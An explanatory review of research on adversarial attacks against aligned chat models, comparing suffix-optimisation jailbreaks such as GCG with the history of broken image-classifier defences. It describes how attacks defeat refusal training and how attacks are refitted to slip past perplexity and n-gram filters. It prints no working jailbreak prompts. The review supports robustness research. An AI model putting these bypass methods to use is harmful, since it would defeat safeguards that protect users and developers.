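# Weak text attacks and overstated robustness in aligned language models

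## Background: aligned chat models, attacks on them, and what a failed attack proves

An aligned chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that its developers have trained to answer users helpfully and to refuse requests for harmful material. Refusal works well on ordinary requests, but users soon found that unusual wording could get around it, and researchers then began to automate the search for such wording. The success rate of an automated attack appears to measure a model's robustness, meaning how well its good behaviour survives hostile input.

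The text attacks available in early 2023 mostly failed on aligned chat models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) argued that these failures were weak evidence of robustness, because the same attacks also failed to find adversarial inputs that were known to exist. Researchers have disagreed since then about how much of the apparent robustness was real.

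### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that a token is generally smaller than a word and larger than a character, and that common short words, prefixes and punctuation marks each have their own. Vocabularies differ in size. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

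The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, by looking up the token's row in a table learned during training. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) gives a table of about 128,000 rows with 8,192 numbers in each. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on those numbers. At the end comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that it comes next:

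$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### What alignment training changes

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual stages of training a chat model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of ideal assistant replies. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the chat model towards replies that the second model scores highly.

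All of these stages change the model's next-token probabilities. After alignment training, a request for dangerous instructions makes the first words of a refusal very likely and the first words of a compliant answer very unlikely. But a compliant answer is still possible, and the training does not necessarily erase what the model learned from the internet. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can try to recover capabilities that the later stages suppressed. An attack is a search for an input that makes the compliant opening likely again.

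The chat format limits which parts of the input an attacker can control. The software surrounds each message with special markers that show whose turn it is. Users can type anything inside their own messages but cannot change the markers, so they never control the last few tokens before the reply begins. Carlini and colleagues point out that earlier work on text attacks often gave the attacker control right up to the output, which made the problem much easier.

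### Kinds of attack and how researchers count successes

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a neural network misbehave. The idea became prominent in image classification, where researchers showed in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture.

Chat models face two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something that the developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or an email that the model will process for an honest user. (Vassilev and colleagues call this second case *indirect* prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for some attacks by users.) The two differ in who gets hurt and in how much of the input the attacker controls, but they are very similar as search problems.

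An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they can see, what resources they may use, and what counts as success. In the conventional threat model for images, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Changes that small leave the image looking the same to a person, so the new label is clearly an error. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that text has no meaningful equivalent. Harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. This makes attacks hard to compare and allows trivial ones. For example, a user can obtain harmful output by pasting in a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it, which reveals little about the model.

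*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and receives either the probabilities of the output tokens or, in the most restricted case, just the finished text. Few people outside a company have white-box access to its private models, but researchers assume it when they want to know the worst case, since an attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less.

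The attack success rate is the share of attempted cases in which the attack produced the unwanted output, according to a stated judge. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) includes only requests that the model refused before the attack, since an answer that was already bad is not evidence of the attack's effect. Judges range from a search for listed words to a second language model that reads the whole reply. Rando and colleagues warn that many automated judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Two papers can therefore correctly calculate different rates for the same attack on the same model if they use different cases or judges.

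### Nudging a pixel and swapping a token

Suppose the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that is high when the model behaves well and low when it does what the attacker wants. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ lists, for every number in the input, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

For images this is nearly all an attacker needs. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, repeats a single step:

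$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. The gradient approximately predicts how the loss changes over a small enough step, so the attack can reduce the loss gradually. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms of this kind, which need little compute, broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could.

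An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot make the token for "cat" slightly more like the token for "dog". The attacker can only keep a token or replace it with another. Embeddings are continuous, so the attacker can still compute gradients with respect to them, but only the rows of the embedding table correspond to tokens. A small step away from one row leads to a point that no typed text can produce, and rounding to the nearest row may bring back the original token.

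The gradient still carries some information. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) follow earlier text attacks in representing each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, all zero except for a one at the current token. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. The gradient $g$ with respect to the vector has an entry for every possible replacement, and swapping token $a$ for token $b$ should change the loss by roughly $g_b - g_a$. Computing the gradient once therefore scores every swap at every position. These scores extrapolate linearly from an infinitesimal change, but a swap is a large change, so the real change in loss can be much smaller than the estimate or have the opposite sign. An attack therefore has to run the model on promising candidates to measure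 their actual loss.

### The target-string loss

Harmfulness has no formula that an optimizer, the search algorithm inside an attack, could lower directly. Attacks therefore usually choose a string of output tokens $x^\star_{n+1}, \dots, x^\star_{n+H}$ and try to make the model produce it. The target-string loss is the negative log probability of that string given the input:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

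The attacker can change only some of the input tokens, often those in an adversarial suffix, a string appended to the request. Suppose the target reply has four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.9, given the tokens before it. The loss is then about 4.9 (in natural logarithms). The first token contributes 4.6 of that, so in this case the attacker can reduce the loss mainly by making the model more likely to start the reply with that token.

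Attacks target the opening words of the model's reply because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, so the attacker need not specify the rest of the answer, which could take many forms. Scoring a short fixed target also takes little compute, since one pass through the model gives its probability, whereas judging a full reply requires generating it token by token.

The loss only approximates what the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues describe a reply in which the model opened with the targeted abusive phrase and then said it was only joking. Their word-matching judge would count that as a success. The loss can also miss a successful attack, since a model can give a harmful answer that begins with different words from the target.

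### How large the search is

Take a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, close to that of Mistral Large 2 and at the small end of the current range. The number of possible suffixes is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$$

A 20-token string drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $20 \times 31{,}999$, or about 640,000, neighbours that differ from it in exactly one token. With a vocabulary of 200,000, there are about $10^{106}$ such strings, each with about 4 million neighbours.

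Attacks make very few queries by comparison. According to Nasr and colleagues, a well-known attack from 2023 optimizes a 20-token suffix over 500 steps, with 512 model queries per step. That is 256,000 queries in total, fewer than it would take to try every one-token change to a single suffix.

Text attacks are difficult because gradients guide the search poorly, not just because the search space is large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each can move up or down by as many as 8 levels out of 255, there are more than $10^{185{,}000}$ permitted images, yet gradient descent searches that space easily. The gradient gives an approximately correct direction for changing an image, but only a rough ranking of the possible discrete changes to a text. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting text searches as "extremely inefficient and close to random search".

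### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves a weakness by producing an input that anyone with the same model can run again. If an attack fails, we know only that one search, with one budget, did not find such an input.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the asymmetry in formal terms for image classifiers. The true adversarial risk of a model is its average loss when the worst input $x'$ in an allowed neighbourhood $N(x)$ replaces each ordinary input $x$. (In their notation $\ell$ is the model's own loss, so the attacker wants it high.) Nobody can compute that worst case exactly, so an evaluator uses whatever input the attack $f$ happens to find:

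$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x))\big]}_{\text{measured risk}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(x')\Big]}_{\text{true risk}}$$

The inequality holds because the attack cannot find an input worse than the worst one. Any attack therefore gives a lower bound on the risk but cannot by itself give an upper bound. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the model's obscurity to that attack.

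The success rate of an attack on a chat model is $r \times d$, where $r$ is the share of requests for which some working input exists under the threat model, and $d$ is the share of those requests on which the attack finds one. A rate of 5 percent could come from a perfect attack on a model that is vulnerable on one request in twenty, or from a poor attack that succeeds on one request in twenty against a model that is vulnerable on every request. More trials of the same attack make the 5 percent more precise but do not distinguish between the two cases, which requires an independent estimate of $d$.

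A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare the claim that a defence works to a theorem, and the evaluation of that defence to a proof. The claim covers every possible attacker, so it is reasonable to start by assuming it is false. They also list ordinary reasons an attack can fall short: something in the model interferes with the gradients, often unintentionally, or the researchers chose poor settings for the attack.

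The second explanation has proved correct for some published defences for image models. Uesato and colleagues re-examined such defences with stronger attacks. The accuracy of one defence on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 75 percent under the original style of evaluation to zero. Another defence, on the smaller image set CIFAR-10, fell from 75 percent to below 10. They found no comparable drop for adversarial training, which trains a model on attack inputs, but its accuracy under attack had started at only 47 percent.

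The size of an attack's search affects measured robustness in text models too. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a retriever, a model that ranks passages by their relevance to a query, with and without adversarial training. When the attack searched at most about 8,000 candidates, the training appeared to cut its success rate sharply. When the search was about sixteen times larger, the benefit looked much smaller.

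A failed attack can still count in a model's favour, but only if there is separate evidence that the attack usually finds a working input when one exists. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study paraphrases that fool classifiers of financial text, and find the same asymmetry between success and failure in a finite search. They also show that a finite search agrees with their idealised attacker if the candidates cover the space of permitted changes closely enough. A few hundred thousand queries come nowhere near covering a space of $10^{90}$ strings, so the separate evidence is needed.

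## The view that robustness in text mostly reflects weak attacks

Some researchers think that this separate evidence already exists and shows that the attacks are weak. In their view, when a chat model withstands an automated search, the search was usually poor. Carlini and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a better text attack may be able to draw harmful output from an aligned model. They pointed to inputs that text attacks were known to miss, and to image attacks that already controlled what multimodal models wrote. The image attacks show that inputs that produce harmful replies exist at the level of embeddings.

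A more basic argument is that developers had not trained these models to withstand optimized inputs, and neural networks do not normally acquire that ability by accident. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2 percent accuracy and altered each image with a single gradient step, which reduced accuracy to 6.4 percent. If ordinary alignment training made chat models robust, it produced as a side effect what image researchers had spent years trying, and mostly failing, to achieve on purpose.

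In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) called current models "completely non-robust". With attacks fitted to each model, they obtained harmful answers to all 50 of their test requests from most of the models they tried, including Llama-2-Chat-7B, a small model from Meta. The earlier papers they cite reported success rates of 4 to 92 percent against that model, depending on the attack. By 2025 Nasr and colleagues had bypassed twelve published defences for language models. They wrote that the testing of such defences was in a worse state than image research had been a decade before.

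The people who hold this view are largely those who broke the image defences. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote two of these three papers on language models and three of the four papers on image defences that follow. Francesco Croce co-wrote the 2024 paper and the test that became standard for image defences. Much of their confidence comes from that experience, so the argument depends on what happened with images and on how similar text is to images.

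### Ten detectors and nine defences

By 2017, researchers had had little success making classifiers label adversarial images correctly, so they turned to detecting and rejecting such images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than believed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. An attacker who knew about the detector and targeted it could defeat all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

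One of the ten defences was a second network that caught about 98 percent of attack images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra label, meaning "attack", and ran their usual optimizer on it. The attack succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about a tenth larger than before. Most of their effort went into choosing the loss, and they found that the obvious choice often made a defence look significantly stronger than it was.

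A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why so many defences had looked good. They examined the nine papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that adversarial images still existed but the gradient no longer led to them. Some defences included a step with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, so that a gradient computed on one random draw was wrong for the next. Still others ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

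### How a defence can hide the gradient

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 with a row of $l$ binary digits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to stop the network from responding nearly linearly to its input, since that behavior was one explanation for adversarial examples.

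If an attacker brightens that pixel from 0.66 to 0.67, the code does not change, so neither does the network's output, and the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero. At the thresholds, where a digit flips, the gradient does not exist. Projected gradient descent therefore has no direction to follow, so the designers wrote an attack that searched over the codes directly. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel free to move by 0.031 of its range, the encoded network was 50 percent accurate under this attack. When they also trained the network on the attack's outputs, accuracy under attack rose to 80 percent.

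Their own results suggested that something was wrong. Adversarial images built for a different network cut accuracy to 67 percent, while the white-box attack, which had full access to the model, left it at 80 percent. With more information, the white-box attack should have done at least as well. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs. A one-step attack may beat an attack with many steps, or random guessing may find adversarial images that a gradient-based attack misses. An attack may also fail on some images even when it can change them without limit, which should defeat any classifier.

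The repair was to run the network forwards with the real encoding, but to compute the gradient as though the encoding were a gradual one:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

Each digit of this substitute stays at zero until the pixel passes the digit's threshold and then rises steadily, which gives the attack a slope to follow. The gradient is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps. Accuracy on the plain encoded network fell from 50 percent to zero. The version with the extra training had learned to resist only the weak attack it was trained against, and its accuracy fell from 80 percent to 30, below the 47 percent that the same kind of training achieved without the encoding.

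A defence can hide the gradient without any discrete step. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a classifier so confident in the right label that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero for almost every pixel. Croce and Hein divided the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and the attack worked much better.

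### Fitted attacks and a standard test

Researchers responded to these failures by adding adaptive attacks to their evaluations. Almost no defence paper included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of the newer defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using existing techniques. Accuracy did not always fall to zero, but most of the defences ended up no better than a baseline model. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

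One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, with the stated aim of ruining the gradient. This made the loss jump as the image changed. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step to smooth out the jumps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0 percent to 0.16 percent. They concluded from the thirteen cases that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

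Croce and Hein's automated test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is a random search that needs no gradient. The variety matters a great deal. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 89 percent under gradient descent with the usual loss and zero with the other loss.

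Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and more than 30 points for 8. AutoAttack is now the usual way to score image defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), for example, draws on a public leaderboard of 186 models that were all evaluated with it. But Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimal test, and their own results show that it can overstate robustness. AutoAttack left a k-Winners-Take-All model with 18.5 percent accuracy, while the fitted attack reduced accuracy to almost zero at practically the same limit on pixel changes.

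### What survived

The two ICLR defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The expression after the minimum is the true adversarial risk defined earlier, where $L$ is the network's loss and $\delta$ is the permitted change to an image $x$ with label $y$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that risk small. In practice, each round of training runs projected gradient descent on a batch of images, then trains the network to label the altered images correctly. The attacks change as the network changes, unlike a fixed collection of attack images.

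On CIFAR-10, the network kept 45.8 percent accuracy under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried, against 87.3 percent on unaltered images. They called this robustness "still far from satisfactory", but it held up under later attacks. Athalye and his co-authors measured 47 percent and could not invalidate the claim. AutoAttack lowered the model's accuracy from a reported 47.04 percent to 44.04 percent, while other defences fell to zero.

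Direct evidence also suggested that the attack was finding nearly the worst inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They could not rule out an isolated input with a much higher loss, but a gradient attack would have had trouble finding it. Croce and Hein note that the developers of one MNIST model had proved that it kept at least 93.32 percent accuracy under any permitted change. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96 percent, so the model is robust and the attack came within at most 0.64 percentage points of the worst case.

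The history is therefore less one-sided than a list of broken defences suggests. Thirty-six of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested lost 10 points or less, many of them variants of adversarial training. Defences also continued to improve, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data keeps 75.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on ordinary images is 93.6 percent, still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

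Adversarial training also works only within narrow limits. The MNIST network trained with pixel changes of up to 0.3 lost accuracy sharply when the changes were slightly larger. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining with a larger limit did not work, which is unsurprising because changes of that size are plainly visible. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

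None of this shows that the chat models of 2023 were robust, because the image defenses that held up were trained against optimized attacks and those models were not. A later language model, R2D2, was trained against an automated suffix attack, which then succeeded only 6 percent of the time in an earlier benchmark. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a prompt with a different structure on a different set of requests, and succeeded 90 percent of the time with the prompt alone and 100 percent after adding a search. This looks like the MNIST network's failure just past the limit it was trained to, except that nobody has such a limit for text.

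### Where the analogy weakens

Thermometer encoding is the closest that image defences came to text. Its designers had to search over discrete codes, and when their search failed, the defence looked robust. The repaired attack worked because the pixel values underneath the codes could still be varied smoothly, and the attacker could submit an ordinary image. A token has no such continuous input underneath, and rounding a continuous vector back to a token can undo the attack's progress. The obstacle in images was usually something a defence had added, which attackers could work around. Text is discrete to begin with, so the results with images give little reason to expect an equally clean repair.

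Image researchers also shared a clear threat model, which made it possible to run the same four attacks on 49 models and compare the results. Text researchers have no such shared model of the threat. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no single attack method that worked well on all the language models they tested, and they warn that even a large suite of static attacks can seriously overestimate robustness.

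Nasr and colleagues, who firmly hold this view, point out what may be the largest difference between attacks on images and attacks on text. Algorithms that need little compute are better than people at breaking image defences. In text, expert humans still regularly find jailbreaks where the algorithms fail, and the algorithms are slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune. On a selected subset of their scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Since a working input therefore existed in every case, the share that the search found, $d$ in the earlier notation, was 0.69. The comparison is uneven, because the competition drew more than 500 people and the search was a single method. The figure may also differ for other defences.

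The human results show directly that models can be vulnerable even when algorithmic attacks fail, which is better evidence of weak attacks than any comparison with images. But they don't indicate that a reliable, low-compute optimizer for text can be found. Nasr and colleagues think image classifiers were the unusual case, because in most of computer security skilled people find the best attacks with the help of software, and each attack fits one system. So they advise researchers who propose a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand, and to make it easy for others to do the same.

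## The view that text is harder to attack and that this protects models

Defenders benefit if nobody can build a reliable, low-compute optimizer for text, whatever the reason, and simple defences that failed for images might then work for language models. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) first made this argument in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They tested three kinds of defence from image research (detection, preprocessing and adversarial training) against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses gradients to shortlist token swaps. GCG had just become the first text optimizer to succeed widely on aligned models.

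They concluded that weak optimizers and heavy compute requirements made adaptive attacks harder in text than in images. But they wrote that a much better optimizer would make language models roughly as easy to attack as image classifiers.

### Filtering out unlikely text

The suffixes that GCG finds usually look like gibberish, and a language model can measure that. The perplexity filter computes the probability of each token in a prompt $X = x_1, \dots, x_n$ given the tokens before it, and lets the prompt through if

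$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(X) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) < T$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Averaging over a long request can leave a short burst of gibberish undetected. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores too high. They set each threshold $T$ at the highest value in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so every request in the collection passed when it had no suffix.

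Without a filter, the suffixes worked well on three of the five open chat models tested, succeeding 70, 79 and 96 percent of the time. The basic filter caught every suffix on four models and 99 percent on the fifth, while the windowed filter caught every suffix on all five.

An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}}$$

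Carlini and Wagner had defeated the MNIST detector in much the same way, but GCG failed to achieve both aims. As the weight $\lambda$ rose, GCG's success rate soon fell below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix. At 0.1, the highest usable weight, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter but only about 20 percent passed the windowed one, and passing did not guarantee a harmful answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that a short string of tokens leaves too little freedom to satisfy both objectives, whereas an image has many thousands of values to adjust.

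One of their results also fits the rival explanation, that the optimizer was poor. With the same weight, a 10-token suffix succeeded 52 percent of the time, against 32 percent for a 20-token suffix. The shorter suffix also passed the windowed filter more often (32 percent against 17). The longer suffix gives the attacker far more strings to choose from, so its worse result suggests that the search limited the attack.

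### The price, and the other defences

The filters also flagged ordinary requests. Jain and colleagues ran them on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions.

| Model computing the perplexity | Harmless requests flagged, basic filter | Harmless requests flagged, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
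| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

They considered it untenable to drop about one harmless request in ten. A flag could still be useful if it triggered further checks of the prompt or helped a company identify malicious users.

One such check is to have a second model paraphrase the prompt, which usually destroys the suffix. This cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79 percent to 5 percent, the same as with no attack, but the quality of answers to ordinary requests fell by 10 to 15 percent. Paraphrasing was also easier to attack than the filter. With white-box access to the paraphrasing model, GCG found an input that made it output a chosen 10-token adversarial string exactly. Jain and colleagues thought this would be much harder if the paraphraser's weights were secret, which they argued is a realistic assumption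 for commercial systems.

Adversarial training, the one defence that had held up for images, did not help here. It requires new attacks at every training step, and a single GCG suffix could take hours to compute even on several GPUs. Jain and colleagues instead trained on harmful prompts written by people, and the suffix attack still succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. The long computing time therefore hinders defenders as well as attackers, because it prevents defenders from training against these attacks.

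### Limiting the attacker's budget

Since text has no equivalent of the pixel limit, Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the number of model evaluations instead. Under this threat model, a defence is valuable if it greatly raises the number of evaluations an attacker needs.

They allowed 513,000 evaluations across two models, the same number as the original GCG attack. They estimated that such attacks require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

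The estimate is about right for undefended image classifiers, which can be attacked with one to five gradient computations, but not for every defended one. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues on k-Winners-Take-All averaged the gradient over 20,000 points at each step, so it would exceed 513,000 evaluations within 26 steps, though one evaluation of a small image classifier takes far less computation than one of a language model. The large gap is between attacks on undefended image classifiers and attacks on text, because a defence that hides the gradient can make an image attack require many evaluations too.

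A fixed search budget also limits the benefit of a longer suffix in text attacks, because the suffix enlarges the space of possible strings but not the number the attack can try. In image attacks, a larger permitted change takes no more computation to search and can only help the attacker.

### Scoring text by counting pairs of tokens

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested the filter again with stronger attacks. They argued that the low success rates in the 2023 experiment had created a false sense of security. They also wanted a measure of how likely a text is that did not depend on the model under attack, so that researchers could compare attacks across models.

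Their scorer is a table of counts. From a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, they counted how often each token follows each other token. If $C$ is a count, the probability of token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$, and the perplexity of a window of eight tokens, are

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}, \qquad \mathrm{PPL}_2(w_1, \dots, w_8) = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

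The filter adds one to the count of each token pair so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. It allows a prompt if every run of eight consecutive tokens scores below 38,276, as 99.9 percent of natural text does. Using sequences longer than pairs made the filter worse because so many of them never occur in the data. The filter needs no neural network to score a prompt, and anyone can look up which pairs made the prompt suspicious.

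Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to the filter. Each attack considers or accepts only changes that pass, whereas Jain and colleagues had added a penalty to the loss. Boreiko and colleagues tested 300 harmful requests on ten open models, all with the same cautious system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

| Attack | How it produces text | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, refitted attack |
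|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Random token swaps inside a hand-written template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Token swaps chosen with gradients | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm, with a language model rewording hand-written prompts | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request after seeing the replies | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A search that extends the prompt with tokens the target model finds likely | 10% | 9% | 10% |

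The original versions of random search and GCG almost never got through, as in 2023, but the refitted versions lost only 7 and 4 percentage points on average. Boreiko and colleagues report that success rates on safety-tuned models are lower than earlier papers suggested, with most of their attacks staying below 50 percent. They also report that discrete optimization significantly outperforms attacks written by language models, even when both must produce likely text.

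That ranking depends heavily on random search, which used a long template written by a person. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework for comparing text optimizers, tested the same template on Google's Gemma 3 12B and found that the attack's success came mainly from the template, not the search. Without random search, the remaining evidence for the ranking is GCG's 24 percent against AutoDAN's 19, and AutoDAN was ahead on four of the ten models.

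The refitted suffixes were not fluent either. Those from random search on Llama 2 7B were still gibberish, with a median perplexity of about 56,000 according to Llama 2 itself, down from about 784,000. The threshold is lenient enough to allow this. A scorer that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary equal probability would assign every text a perplexity of 32,000, not far below the limit.

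A stricter threshold gave more protection. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that 95 percent of natural text passed, it was hard to get random search above a 25 percent success rate on Llama 2 7B, compared with 63 percent in the main experiment. The 2023 windowed filter was stricter still and passed only 91 percent of harmless requests. The two papers therefore disagree partly about how many ordinary users a filter can acceptably block. A filter may also block speakers of some languages more than others. The pair-counting filter rejected 0.3 percent of requests in English, but 29 percent of the same requests in German and 69 percent in Finnish.

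Boreiko and colleagues also attacked a windowed filter of the 2023 kind, set to pass 99.9 percent of harmless requests. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the attack's success rate fell from 90 to 62 percent, the same drop as with the pair-counting filter. The attack needed about seven times as much computation as with no filter, compared with one and a half times for the pair-counting filter. Jain and colleagues had predicted that filters would make attacks require more computation, and this one did. Boreiko and colleagues consider the extra computation a danger because a researcher with a fixed budget may stop too early and conclude that the model is safe.

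Researchers continued to use attack budgets after the filter experiment. Boreiko and colleagues counted floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, because some model evaluations take more computation than others. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a cap from that work, $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations or roughly one GCG run, to compare 14 optimizers on four newer models. Variants of GCG ranked highest, and the ranking stayed mostly the same with smaller budgets.

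### Attacks that write fluent text

Other researchers changed the kind of text an attack produces. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) replaces words in a harmful request with near-synonyms. It keeps a replacement if this moves the model's internal representation of the prompt closer to the average for harmless prompts and a second model classifies the meaning as unchanged. The attack needs no suffix or target string.

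They tested the word-replacement attack against a stricter perplexity filter, which slides a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless prompts. On Mistral 7B, the attack succeeded 71.1 percent of the time after filtering, while GCG fell from 79.9 percent to zero. The word-replacement attack succeeded much less often on more resistant models, at 23.9 percent on Llama 3 8B and 8.2 percent on Llama 2 7B. Random search fell from 91.2 percent to zero on Llama 3 8B after filtering, but it was not adapted to the filter. Boreiko and colleagues had shown how much of its success random search can recover when it is adapted to a filter, although they used a different filter.

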